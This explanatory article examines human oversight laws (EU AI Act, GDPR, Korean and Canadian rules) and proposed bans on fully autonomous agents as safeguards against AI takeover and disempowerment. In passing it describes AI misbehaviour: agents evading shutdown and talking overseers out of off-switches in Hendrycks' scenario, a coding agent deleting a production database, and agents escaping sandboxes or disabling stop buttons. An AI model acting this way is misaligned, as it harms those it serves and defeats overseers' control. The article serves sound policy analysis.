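# Human oversight mandates and limits on fully autonomous AI agents as protection against takeover and disempowerment

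## What are takeover and disempowerment, and how does handing decisions to AI connect them?

Human oversight mandates are rules that require people to monitor an artificial intelligence (AI) system and to be able to override or stop it. Stricter proposals would bar AI systems from making some decisions at all, or ban building systems that act with no human control. Such rules can catch mistakes and leave someone answerable for them. They may also matter for two much larger dangers, takeover and disempowerment. In a takeover, AI systems with aims that nobody intended seize control from people. In disempowerment, people gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state, without anyone seizing it, as AI takes on the work they used to do. Some argue that both dangers depend on the ordinary practice of letting AI systems decide things without asking, so limiting this practice would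 protect against both.

### Agents and delegation

Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, choosing the steps as it goes and using software tools to do things like search the web, change a database, send an email or make a payment. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that experts have not agreed on a definition, but that most agents plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence. Most of the agents that companies now adopt are built around a language model, the kind of program that also runs a chatbot, with instructions, tools and sometimes a memory. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs an international scientific review of AI safety, said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests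 the Limits of Oversight* that an agent can work on a problem for hours or days, and that "having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight."

Delegation means giving an AI system authority to decide or act without a person deciding each time. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide how to proceed. A programming agent that can browse the web and change files, but only with a person's approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. An agent that can freely search a company's files to diagnose faults but cannot change them has more autonomy and a smaller action-space. Rules can reduce autonomy through an autonomy cap, which sets the most an AI system may do without human approval, or shrink the action-space, for example by cutting off an agent's access to the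 company's bank account.

### Takeover, gradual disempowerment and structural risk

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen even when nobody specifies a bad goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go to the spot.

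Takeover means misaligned AI systems seizing control from people against their will. It has never happened, so the examples are hypothetical. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes one scenario, which it labels speculative. In it, companies give AI agents open-ended goals, bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Agents that gain influence and avoid shutdown do better than the others, so they spread. Some entrench themselves in power grids and financial systems, where they are hard to switch off, and persuade their overseers that an easily reached off-switch is a needless liability. When people later want their authority back, they have few ways to regain it.

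The real incidents are far smaller than a takeover. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. The incident shows what an agent can do with access that someone has already given it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which cites the incident, demonstrates in experiments that agents can slip out of control even when their task is legitimate and solvable.

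*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for a process in which AI replaces people in one role after another until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". No AI system has to be hostile for this to happen, and each may follow its instructions throughout. The paper's closest existing parallel is the rentier state, whose government relies on oil revenue or similar income more than on taxes from its citizens. Such a government depends less on its people and can ignore them more easily. The same might happen with a government that relied on taxes from AI companies.

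*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and every realistic means of getting it back, so temporary delegation or mere dependence on AI does not qualify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems. On this view, people stand to lose their say over outcomes, which is distinct from control over each action, though the two may be connected.

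Gradual disempowerment is a kind of structural risk, which comes from incentives and institutions and can arise even when each AI system does what it is told. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates structural risk with the railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed reading of the First World War, interlocking train timetables that worked as designed forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and so helped to start and widen the war. IMDA gives a smaller-scale example involving AI, in which pricing agents at competing firms could observe each other's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to collude.

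Much of the literature uses the term "loss of control", which Bengio and colleagues divide into an active form, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. These correspond roughly to takeover and gradual disempowerment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) traces the passive form to delegation under competitive pressure and to strong trust in AI systems' decisions. Takeover has received more attention, since conventional accounts of AI catastrophe typically involve a sudden takeover and, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the gradual scenarios are recent.

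### One invoice under three arrangements

How much a company delegates when it "uses an agent" depends on where people are involved in the process. Paying invoices is a routine task that shows this clearly.

Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors an email inbox for PDF invoices. The agent extracts the amounts and dates, matches the sender to a list of vendors (by VAT number where it can, by name and address otherwise), suggests an account for each line and drafts an entry for the company's books. A person must approve the draft before the agent posts it, and must also approve any new vendor. This is called having a human in the loop, which means that someone has to approve an action before the system takes it. If the company let the same agent send payments on the same terms, a clerk would have to approve each one first.

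IMDA describes a looser arrangement where the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Suppose the company sets that amount at €5,000. The agent can pay a €300 stationery bill by itself but needs the clerk's approval to pay a €40,000 machinery bill. The threshold is an autonomy cap that keeps a human in the loop only for large payments.

With a human on the loop, the agent pays every invoice by itself while the clerk watches a running list and can block a payment or halt the agent. Payments no longer stop when the clerk goes to lunch, as they did under the earlier arrangement, so a fraudulent one may clear before anyone sees it. This arrangement is attractive because it scales. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long, complex sequences of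 actions. It recommends a mixture of approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, with looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

Under full autonomy, the agent pays invoices, adds vendors and settles disputes with suppliers, and nobody is watching or able to step in. An auditor may find a bad payment months later, when the money has gone. Companies have moved some way towards this. According to *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, by the market research firm Forrester, businesses already let AI carry out accounts-payable work from end to end in specific uses, with minimal human intervention. Forrester calls the trend "supervised autonomy", which sounds closer to a human on the loop than to full autonomy.

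Definitions of "fully autonomous" differ. On a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a fully autonomous system performs all tasks without oversight or control. On a scale by Feng and colleagues, summarised in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), the agent at the top level operates fully autonomously under human monitoring. The invoice agent with a clerk watching would therefore be fully autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale but not on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Microsoft calls its payables agent autonomous even though it cannot post an invoice without approval. Below, "fully autonomous" describes an agent that acts without human control, and where an author defines the term differently, the difference matters.

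Under any of these arrangements, oversight can be nominal, meaning that the overseer does not assess what is approved. Microsoft's agent accepts up to 100 emails a day, with up to ten attachments each. At that limit, one clerk working an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds per attachment. A clerk who keeps up by clicking "approve" without reading follows the company's procedure, but the agent is in effect paying the bills alone.

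### The argument for limiting delegation

The case for treating limits on delegation as a protection against both dangers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition rewards delegation.
2. Delegation gives misaligned systems the means to do harm.
3. Delegation also removes people whose participation kept institutions responsive.
4. So a rule that reduces delegation reduces both dangers.

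Some researchers argue that competition, rather than carelessness, leads firms and states to hand decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, because AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions. In a possible scenario Hendrycks describes, overseers check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months or years with nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to save money. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a real example of competition undermining safety, Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles.

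A misaligned AI system can do little damage if it cannot act on its aims, and delegating decisions to it can give it the means to act. Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control would require three things: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. They describe the environment in terms of the importance of the systems the AI touches, the resources it can reach, and the actions it has permission to take, such as running code, opening accounts or making payments. If a misaligned invoice agent can only write drafts, the harm is limited to bad drafts. If it also has a bank account and access to cloud computing, it could, in principle, rent servers and run copies of itself on them.

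The premise about participation extends the argument to gradual disempowerment. It relies on a claim by Kulveit and colleagues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because they could not run without people. If that is right, replacing the clerk with an AI agent matters even when the agent makes no mistakes.

Three kinds of rules might reduce delegation. Legal oversight duties, such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, require that people be able to monitor and override AI systems in sensitive uses. Bans on full autonomy would forbid developing or using agents that act without human control. Mitchell and colleagues urged this in 2025, arguing that risks to people rise with autonomy. Under purchasing conditions, a government buys or uses an AI system only if its supplier accepts limits on what the system may do on its own.

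Even if the claims about competition, misaligned systems and participation are all true, such a rule might not reduce both dangers. It has to cover the delegation that creates the danger. A law about invoices and loan applications may not cover an AI company that uses its own models for AI research, a practice known as internal deployment. The delegation that creates the danger may also differ between the two. A takeover might happen through a few systems with far-reaching permissions, whereas gradual disempowerment would happen through the delegation of millions of ordinary jobs, none of them alarming on its own.

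The person overseeing an agent also has to actually check its work. If a rule requires a clerk to review 1,000 attachments a day, the clerk cannot check them properly, and the agent has as much power over the company's money as it had before. IMDA warns that the problem gets worse as agents improve, because people more readily trust a system that is usually right.

The work must also not move elsewhere. If one company has to keep its clerks and a competitor across the border does not, the competitor may save money and win the customers too. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory oversight and limits on AI autonomy, but they expect both to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They add that if only some countries accept such limits, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say.

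## What do human oversight laws require?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the best-known legal duty to keep AI under human oversight. The duty covers only high-risk systems, a category that depends more on a system's purpose than on how autonomously it operates. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it.

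### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can qualify as high-risk through product safety law or through a list of sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the product route covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, if the product falls under one of the EU laws in Annex I and an outside body must assess its safety before sale. AI that sets the dose in an insulin pump would probably qualify.

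Annex III, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections.

A system with a listed use can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6 allows this in four cases: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people (automatically evaluates them from their personal data) does not qualify for any of these exceptions. Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must document their reasoning, register the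 system and show the assessment to the authorities on request.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to narrow the product route. AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. Comparable requirements for AI in machines are to appear in the separate machinery regulation and apply by August 2028.

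### Two agents, one of them high-risk

Suppose a company buys two agents. One reads job applications, ranks the candidates and drafts rejection letters, which a recruiter sends. The other tracks which office supplies are running low, chooses vendors, places orders and pays with a company card, and nobody approves the orders.

The screening agent is high-risk because recruitment is in Annex III, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. The Commission says a similar system, which matches jobseekers with vacancies, does more than preparatory work even when a recruiter makes the final decision, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. Ranking applicants on their personal data probably also counts as profiling, which would rule out the exceptions anyway. Adding a human in the loop is not enough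 to exempt a system either. *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's commentary on the Commission's draft guidance, explains that human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement on finished human work.

The purchasing agent has far more autonomy, but the Act does not classify it as high-risk. Buying printer paper is not on the list of sensitive uses and the agent is not a safety component of anything, so the Act's oversight duties do not apply to it, however much money it can spend. The same is true of the invoice agent described earlier, and very likely of a coding agent like the one that deleted the database of a Replit customer. This classification is poorly suited to preventing takeover, because an agent with far-reaching permissions may have no listed use.

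Many agents are harder to classify because they have no single purpose, and one agent might both order paper and sort job applications. Classification starts from the intended purpose that the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of how the Act applies to agents, reports that the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk by default. To avoid that, the provider would have to explicitly limit the system's purpose and exclude high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the small print would not be enough if the same materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible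 and foreseeable.

If the final guidelines keep that approach, they will cover many general office agents but not the narrow purchasing agent, whose supplier offered it only for purchasing. If the company itself converts that agent to screen job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original supplier must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

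### What providers must build in

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the overseer must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter should be able to notice that the screening agent has begun to reject everyone from one university;
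- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 80 is a probability or a place in a ranking;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

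The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore affects what Article 14 requires, but only for a system that is already high-risk.

Nothing on the list requires a person to approve each decision. A human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, could be enough. The supplier of the screening agent could provide a dashboard, a warning about over-reliance, an explanation of the scores and a stop button, and still let the agent reject candidates by itself. Article 14 therefore mostly requires that oversight be possible, and it sets no general limit on how autonomous high-risk systems can be.

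The passage most relevant to takeover is Recital 73, in the Act's preamble. Recitals explain the law but do not impose duties of their own. According to the *Recital 73* page from Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that hosts a copy of the text, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system responds to its human operator and has built-in constraints it cannot override. Such constraints matter because a stop button is of little use if the agent can disable it. Article 14 itself does not explicitly require them.

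Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that providers of AI agents can meet the requirements of Article 14. They think compliance depends on an overseer being able to follow the system's behaviour in real time and on someone being able to halt or reverse its actions. Agents may act too fast for an overseer to follow, or work in groups that are hard to monitor. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, which is difficult when the agent faces new situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. For example, if the screening agent rejects a candidate who then takes another job, stopping the agent does not restore the lost opportunity.

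Agent providers often build on another company's language model. To explain an agent's limitations and likely failures, they need detailed information about that model, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's disclosure rules do not require model developers to share enough of it.

### The two-person check

Article 14 does require a human in the loop for one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If national law allowed a stadium to use such a system, and its cameras identified a visitor as a banned fan, two members of staff would have to confirm the match before anyone turned the visitor away.

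The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because police forces and border agencies are the most obvious users of this technology. A false match by either can lead to an arrest.

Article 26 sets a different safeguard for police searches of recorded footage. Police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output. In a targeted search for a suspect, they also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

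### What deployers must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to those instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk covered by the Act, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system on workers, employers must tell them and their representatives. They must also tell job applicants when AI makes or helps make decisions about them.

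Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between deployers' duties and providers' duties. Providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but on their reading the Act does not oblige deployers to put those measures into practice. They describe the deployer's monitoring duty as passive observation, plus suspending use when a risk appears. The only explicit requirement about oversight itself is that the people in charge of it be competent. This is strange, because the deployer is closest to what the system does.

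The Act can be read more strictly. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests the drafters expected deployers to implement them. If the instructions for the screening agent required recruiters to read every application before rejecting it, an employer who ignored this would arguably be breaking the law. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge the duty to follow instructions but think it is unclear whether that duty includes setting up complex oversight mechanisms.

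Even on the stricter reading, much depends on the provider's instructions, and a provider selling a labour-saving product has little commercial reason to make them demanding. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, or requires the deployer to show that its overseers catch errors. An employer that gives a trained recruiter full authority to overrule the agent might therefore satisfy Article 26 even if the oversight is nominal.

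The 2026 amendment left both articles unchanged but weakened a more general training duty. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in it. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A separate rule still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

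### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. The EU's main stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, though competitiveness was also a motive.

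A high-risk system lawfully sold or put into service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, so one early sale also exempts later identical copies. If the supplier first sells the screening agent in November 2027, private employers could keep buying and using it indefinitely without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

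In practice, agents may soon lose the exemption, because suppliers update them often and replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change in design. The exemption still gives suppliers a reason to put products on the market before the deadline and avoid changing them afterwards.

### Loss of control in the code of practice

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which most agents run on, already apply. They bind the model's developer, so they can affect the purchasing agent indirectly even though Article 14 does not cover it. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from the models' advanced capabilities. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this.

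Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the code, but the preamble to the 2026 amendment states that such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity, which would leave the authorities to prove that a developer had not complied. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the code does bring this presumption.

The code requires every developer of such a model to assess four risks. One is loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. Developers have to test how a model behaves as part of an agent, with tools and a goal to pursue over many steps, as well as how it answers single questions. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.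 If the risk is not acceptable, they have to restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again.

The code lists a model's ability to evade human oversight and a lack of oversight where people use it as sources of risk, but gives much less detail on how to respond. Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific measures for controlling agents, such as oversight protocols or emergency stops, beyond a brief reference to making a model's reasoning visible. A developer could therefore test carefully for loss of control without limiting what customers delegate to the finished agent.

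The code also requires the company to decide who is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Risk oversight here concerns how the company manages its risks and does not put a person in charge of watching each agent.

The code's idea of loss of control is close to takeover. Gradual disempowerment is not among the four named risks, although developers must also look for other systemic risks. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That criterion is hard to apply to a dependence on AI that builds up through millions of ordinary deployments, many of them on cheaper and older models.

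### Other European rules

Until the high-risk rules begin, the most important EU-wide limit on automated decisions about people is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual examples are automatic refusal of credit and online recruitment without human involvement. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

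Article 22 comes closer to an autonomy cap than Article 14 does, because it restricts the decision itself. But it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if the screening agent rejects candidates without a recruiter, but if a recruiter clicks "approve" on every rejection, the employer may argue that a person decided. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In principle, then, nominal oversight is not enough to avoid Article 22, although an outsider may find it hard to prove that a recruiter never read the file.

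The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. There is no exception for consent or contract. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must be able to override decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for overriding decisions, a protection the AI Act does not give its overseers. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers. Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation and a review of decisions that affect them.

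A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Whether a rider can already rely on these protections depends on whether their country met the deadline and how it wrote the rules.

### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's approach. Article 34 requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI to manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users and have people manage and supervise the system. High-impact systems are those that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, including health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. As in Europe, an agent that buys office supplies would ordinarily fall outside this category. The Act itself does not require a person to approve each outcome. The government promised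 a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private companies, and covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must assess it and assign it one of four impact levels, based on how seriously its decisions could affect things like people's rights, health or economic interests, and how lasting and reversible the effects would be. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

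Of these general rules, the Canadian directive sets the clearest limit on autonomy. An official can look up the level and see whether the system may decide alone, and the limit gets tighter as the stakes rise. The limit still depends on somebody assessing the stakes correctly. The term "final decision" also has the same weakness as "solely" in the GDPR, since an official with a long queue may simply accept what the system proposes.

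### The harms these laws were written to prevent

Nearly all these rules protect individuals from bad decisions about them. Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission worries that AI used in recruitment may perpetuate historical discrimination and that systems that monitor workers may undermine their privacy. The two-person check guards against mistaken identification. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive let people challenge a refusal or dismissal that no person considered. Canada's directive aims to keep government decisions fair, lawful and open to challenge.

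The laws rely on these harms having identifiable victims, such as a rejected applicant or a suspended driver. They attach duties to decisions about particular people and, in several cases, give those people the right to an explanation or a review. When a company replaces its office buyer with an agent, the agent's decisions may not be about any particular person. Its choice of paper supplier infringes no one's rights, even if thousands of companies replace their buyers and people lose influence over how businesses spend money.

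Only the EU's code for general-purpose models names or closely describes takeover, which it covers under loss of control. Under the other rules, protection against takeover would be a side effect. For example, a stop button intended to protect job applicants might also help against a misaligned screening agent, if the agent could not disable it and the recruiter noticed the problem in time. Article 14 does not require a stop button for the purchasing agent, which has a company card and no supervisor.

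## What would a ban on fully autonomous agents forbid?

Most of the laws described so far apply to an AI system based on its purpose. A ban on fully autonomous agents would apply regardless of purpose, but the proposed definitions of full autonomy differ so much that the same agent can be illegal under one and legal under another.

Suppose a software company starts a coding agent one evening with a list of forty bugs. The agent reads the company's code, writes fixes and tests them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot reach the live product. It can spend up to €200 on computing, and nobody watches it. The next morning an engineer reads the fixes and decides which to use.

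### Five levels of control

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, made an often-cited case against developing fully autonomous agents in 2025. An early statement of it, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), ranks systems by how much control passes from the developer to the model. Its five levels look like this for a program that handles complaints about missing parcels:

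| Level | What the model decides | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Every function and when it runs | The model summarises the complaint for a clerk |
| Router | When each function runs | Which functions exist | The model sends the complaint to the refunds team or the delivery team |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions exist and when they run | The model fills in the order number for a tracking search |
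| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | The high-level functions | The model searches, emails the courier, reads the reply and issues a refund |
| Fully autonomous agent | All possible functions and when they run | The definition of the high-level functions | The model has no tool for the courier's website, so it writes one and runs it |

The model's control generally increases from one level to the next, though slightly unevenly. A router decides when each function runs, but at the next level up the developer makes that decision. At the top level, the model can create abilities that its developer never gave it.

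Hugging Face reviewed recent agent products and research to judge whether ceding this control is worthwhile, and sorted the benefits and risks by the values that developers appeal to, such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. An agent that organises someone's documents may save time, but its mistakes can cascade over many steps and take longer to find and repair. An agent connected to a bank account can shop for its owner, but it can also empty the account. On safety, Hugging Face notes that individually harmless-looking steps can cause harm in combination, and that an agent operating a computer as a person would can delete files or use a stored credit card without setting off any alarm.

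The review concludes that risks to people increase as users give up more control. Its main reason is that developers want agents so that they no longer have to predict every action a system may take, which also means that nobody has checked those actions in advance. Hugging Face therefore recommends against developing fully autonomous agents, but accepts that less autonomous ones may be worth their risks, depending on the tasks available to them and the control that people keep.

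### Ordinary coding agents and the top level

The overnight agent writes and runs new code, so it counts as fully autonomous in the table. So do ordinary coding agents, which are among the most widely used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's customers, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on its public interface. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* repeats a finding from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Depending on the definition, a ban would forbid either something that nobody runs or the most popular use of agents.

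Hugging Face describes fully autonomous agents more narrowly in its text than in its table. Its example is agents that write and run their own code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer", and it warns that these agents could override all human control. The four researchers' later paper similarly refers to code beyond predefined constraints. Whether the overnight agent meets this description depends on what counts as a constraint.

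A developer can limit which code the model writes, for instance by making it choose from a list of approved commands. If only this kind of limit counts, the overnight agent is fully autonomous, because it has no such limit. A developer can also let the model write any code but run it in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. If that counts, the agent is not fully autonomous, because it could delete every file in the sandbox without affecting the live product, and the engineer would still decide what to use.

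The second reading fits the argument better, since the worry is about agents that can override people. It also makes the ban depend on how secure the sandbox is. An agent that escaped through a flaw in the sandbox would become fully autonomous, although nobody had changed its design. The spending limit raises a similar problem. If the cloud provider refuses any charge above €200, the limit holds whatever code the agent writes, but a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions holds only as long as the agent follows them.

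### From operator to observer

The person who uses the agent does not appear in Hugging Face's table, which divides control between developer and model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, put that person at the centre and define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate five levels with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same throughout, and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

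- As an **operator**, the user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
- As a **collaborator**, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- As a **consultant**, the user gives advice and preferences. The agent does the work, and the user can pause it and ask for changes but cannot take over.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
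- As an **observer**, the user can read a log of what the agent does and has an emergency off-switch, but no other control.

The overnight agent could be at either of the top two levels, depending on where its job ends. If the job includes putting the fixes into the product, the engineer who signs them off is an approver. If the job ends with a list of proposed fixes, the agent has done all of it alone and the engineer was at most an observer. Feng and colleagues place two real coding agents, SWE Agent and Devin, at the approver level, as of June 2025.

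*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but it does not call for a ban. It describes two kinds of exception. In some tasks, the information may be so complex that a person who stepped in would add errors. In others, the agent works in a closed environment, such as a sandbox, where its actions have no outside consequences. The overnight agent might qualify for the second exception, but only until someone uses its code.

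The essay also gives a reason to doubt that a ban should begin at the top level, observer. Suppose one agent can earn money on its own and another can do so only after a user clicks "approve". A company's safety tests might rate the first as more dangerous, but the risks are similar if the click is a formality. A misaligned agent might even gradually persuade a bored approver to accept riskier actions. A ban that began at the observer level would still permit the second agent.

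Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates as an alternative. An outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit organisation, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. If the company later gave the overnight agent access to the live product, it would need a new certificate. Regulators could set this cap on autonomy at any level, and full prohibition would be one option. Companies can also use the levels internally. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the levels and attaches stricter controls to the higher ones.

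### Systems that set their own objectives

An agent can work unattended for days and still pursue only the goal that someone gave it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) calls AI fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and lacks "responsible human oversight". The ability to develop objectives is the third of three levels that the paper takes from a 1990 model of intelligent control. At the first level a system achieves set objectives, and at the second it adapts to changes in its environment. The paper leaves the form of oversight to the developers and others in each field.

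Under this definition, the overnight agent is probably legal. It adapts when a fix fails, but the company chose its objective. Subgoals are harder to classify. If the agent decides that it must rewrite the payment system to fix a bug in it, that could count as setting a new objective or as finding a means to the one it was given.

Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments of varying strength, covering existential threat, bias, security flaws, job losses and blind trust in machines, among other concerns. One relies on a count of AI incidents in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed past 600 after the launch of ChatGPT. The count shows that AI causes more reported trouble as more people use it, but it does not separate autonomous systems from other AI systems.

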